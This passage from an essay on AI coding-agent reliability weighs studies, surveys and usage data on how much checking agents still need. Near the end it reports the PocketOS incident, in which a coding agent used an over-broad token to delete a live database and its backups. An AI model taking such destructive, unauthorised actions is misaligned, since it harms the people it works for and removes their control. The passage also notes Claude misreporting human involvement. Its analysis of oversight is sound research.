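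By April 2026, the company was close to its goal and labeled about 90% of its pull requests as written by AI. Developers' output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. The gains were largest in newer codebases and very small in old ones, which may help explain why METR's first trial, on projects averaging ten years old, found none. The developers chose when to adopt AI, so the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

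Each reviewer had to handle about twice as many pull requests as before. Automated reviewers soon reviewed more pull requests than people did, and people increasingly approved changes without comment. If reviewers were catching a smaller share of failures, then by the formula for imperfect review, the agents had to be more reliable to be worth using.

The rate at which the company undid changes stayed flat, as did the rate of fixes after changes were accepted. This is the best evidence here that a company can check less without obvious harm. However, the company made twice as many changes, so it also undid about twice as many, and neither measure includes faults that nobody has noticed yet. The researchers also consider the company an unusually favorable case because it paid for unlimited use of AI tools.

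*Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) compared 669 developers before and after agents arrived in their projects. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive, but so did those of 228 developers whose projects had no agent activity. Agents may therefore not be the reason that people review less carefully. Developers who worked with agents also did somewhat more testing. If some of the comparison group used agents without this showing in project records, though, the study would understate the agents' influence.

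### How much freedom users give agents

Users' behavior also indicates how far they trust agents. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyzed use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code, mostly from late 2025 and early 2026. By default, users have to approve each action the agent takes. Users with fewer than 50 sessions turned off these approvals in about 20% of sessions, and users with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%.

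Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for new users. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. If interruptions were independent, an experienced user would go 20 turns without interrupting about 15% of the time. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving every step to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. Some of the change may instead come from people who distrust the agent quitting before they have used it 750 times.

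The most common reason for interrupting, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or corrections. This category combines the two reasons most relevant to the dispute. Missing context suggests that the agent lacked knowledge it could not find, while a correction may only mean that it made a mistake it usually avoids. Only 5% of interruptions were to change the requirements.

The median turn lasted 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October and January. The increase was smooth and did not jump with each new model. Within Anthropic, the average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December, while success on the hardest tasks doubled. People were still steering the agents in December, as they were in OpenAI's records.

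Anthropic infers that existing models could handle more autonomy than people give them. It cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 could do tasks of nearly five hours with a 50% success rate, though it notes that the two measures aren't directly comparable. But a user who would lose 200 hours to an undetected failure has good reason to keep watching an agent that fails half the time, so the caution may be sensible rather than a habit that users will outgrow.

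The company also examined nearly a million actions by agents that its customers had built. It estimated that a person was involved in some way in 73% of them, and that only 0.8% were irreversible. Claude produced these estimates and sometimes reported human involvement where there was none, so the true share of supervised actions is probably lower. People were also less involved in complex tasks (67%) than in the simplest ones (87%). Approving every step takes longer when a task has more steps, so agents can get the least supervision on the work where they are most likely to fail.

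Use has since grown. In a study of about 400,000 sessions up to April 2026, Anthropic reports that users spend an average of 20 hours a week with Claude Code. This shows that users find it useful, but it does not measure how much of its work they leave unchecked.

### What developers say about checking

Companies that sell tools for reviewing or debugging code paid for most of the recent surveys on checking agents' work. The results may be accurate, but the sponsors benefit when checking looks like a serious problem, and they influence which questions are asked.

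CodeRabbit, which sells AI code review, sponsored a LeadDev survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders in the US and Europe. *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code* (Kerner, 2026) reports that 82% of respondents said developers still manually review most or all AI-written code before accepting it. But the reviews are often shallow. Fifty-eight percent of respondents said they understand the intent of the code but not every detail, and 11% said they mostly check that it runs and passes tests. Only 18% said reviewers regularly have enough context to judge how a change affects the rest of the system.

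In the same survey, 47% said their organizations have agents review code they wrote themselves. Only 22% of organizations track the defects that get past review, so few can tell how well this works.

CodeRabbit's chief executive told Kerner that most of the company's own low-risk changes go out without human review, while changes to payments or access rules should go to an engineer who owns that area. This is an example of the second threshold. A company can stop checking work where failures do little harm long before it can stop checking the rest.

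A less favorable survey, by the research firm Coleman Parkes, questioned 300 senior engineering leaders at large US and UK companies with complex, critical software. Undo, which sells debugging tools, commissioned it, according to InfoQ's *Survey Finds AI-Generated Code Increases Debugging and Failure Rates* (2026). Stokel-Walker (2026), in *AI code causes real world production outages*, reports that 81% had experienced an incident or outage linked to AI coding tools in the previous six months, and that 79% said they were releasing software no faster than before AI. The leaders estimated that their engineers spent 16.9 hours a week debugging and 9.8 hours producing code.

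The 81% figure is weak evidence of how reliable agents are, because large companies make so many changes. If a company accepted 1,700 AI-written changes in six months, and each had a one-in-1,000 chance of causing an incident, it would have an 82% chance of at least one. So the survey result is compatible with agents whose changes are safe 99.9% of the time. Telling whether AI made incidents more common would also require the same figure for code written by people.

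Lightrun, which also sells debugging tools, published a survey of 200 people who lead software operations. Its main result was that 43% of AI-written code needs manual debugging after release (Knowles, 2026, *AI code still needs production debugging, report finds*). Few companies could measure this share directly, so the figure probably reflects respondents' impressions more than recorded data.

METR, which doesn't sell coding tools, has its own reasons to distrust self-reports. In early 2026, it asked 349 technical workers, 87 of them software engineers, how much AI helped them (METR, 2026). The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of how much AI raised the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times across three questions. Speed can rise more than value because people use AI for less important jobs they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive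 dashboard that takes minutes to build.

Even the lower figures may be too high. METR's staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, and they knew that developers in the first trial had misjudged AI's effect by about 40 percentage points. Seven people reported at least a tenfold gain on two or more questions. METR could inspect the work of two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, so the sample may be unrepresentative.

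Surveys and field studies are hard to combine because they measure different things. Wittig (2026), in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results*, reviewed research on AI coding assistants and found 187 measures related to productivity, while a typical study used only five. Even with honest and careful answers, none of the surveys described here could show that agents are ready to work alone, because respondents can report the failures they found and the time they think they saved, but not the failures that nobody has found. Whether it is safe to stop checking depends on those undetected failures.

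### Counting how bad a failure is

Marc Brooker, an engineer at Amazon Web Services (AWS), argues in *It's time to be right* (2026) that defects will limit the use of agents more than a lack of capabilities will. He says agents are still useful for throwaway scripts and experiments when defects are frequent but minor, but when defects are rare but serious, agents are of much use only to experts who can review and debug the work. AWS sells tools meant to prevent such defects, but the distinction between how often defects occur and how serious they are is useful regardless.

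Brooker wants benchmarks to record the severity of failures as well as their number. A pass@10 score, for example, doesn't show whether the failed attempts contained serious, hard-to-notice errors.

Two agents with the same success rate can lose very different amounts of time through their failures. Suppose both succeed on 98% of four-hour tasks. Every failure by the first loses two hours, for an average loss of 2.4 minutes per task. The second agent's failures are the same except that one in 20 loses 4,000 hours, which raises its average loss to about four hours per task, as long as doing the work by hand. A company could leave the first agent unsupervised but not the second, and a benchmark that reports only success rates would not distinguish them.

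A rare and serious failure occurred at PocketOS, a small company whose software runs car-rental businesses. According to Hackread's *Cursor AI Agent Wipes PocketOS Database and Backups in 9 Seconds*, the coding agent Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task on April 24, 2026, in a staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It used an access token with far broader permissions than the task needed. Jer Crane, the company's founder, recounts in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* that the agent then deleted the live database and the backups stored with it, using a single command to Railway, the company's hosting provider.

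Particle.news' *Claude-Powered Agent Wipes PocketOS Production Database and Backups* reports that Railway's system required no confirmation for the deletion. PocketOS had to use a three-month-old backup, and its customers lost access to reservations and other records they needed that weekend. Railway later recovered the data from off-site backups.

The agent made the mistake, but its permissions and the location of the backups determined how much damage it did. Better safeguards could therefore bring full automation closer without changing the agent. If they cut the average loss per undetected failure from 4,000 hours to 40, the success rate needed to skip a 45-minute review of a four-hour task would fall from 99.98% to 97.9%. The difference is about two nines of reliability, which would take two to three and a half years to gain at the pace calculated earlier from METR's trend.

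Safeguards of this kind work best against destructive actions. They do little about faulty code that a company deploys believing it to be correct, such as a billing program without the rounding rule from the earlier example. Permission limits wouldn't prevent this error, because the agent was allowed to write the program, and a backup would preserve the wrong invoices.
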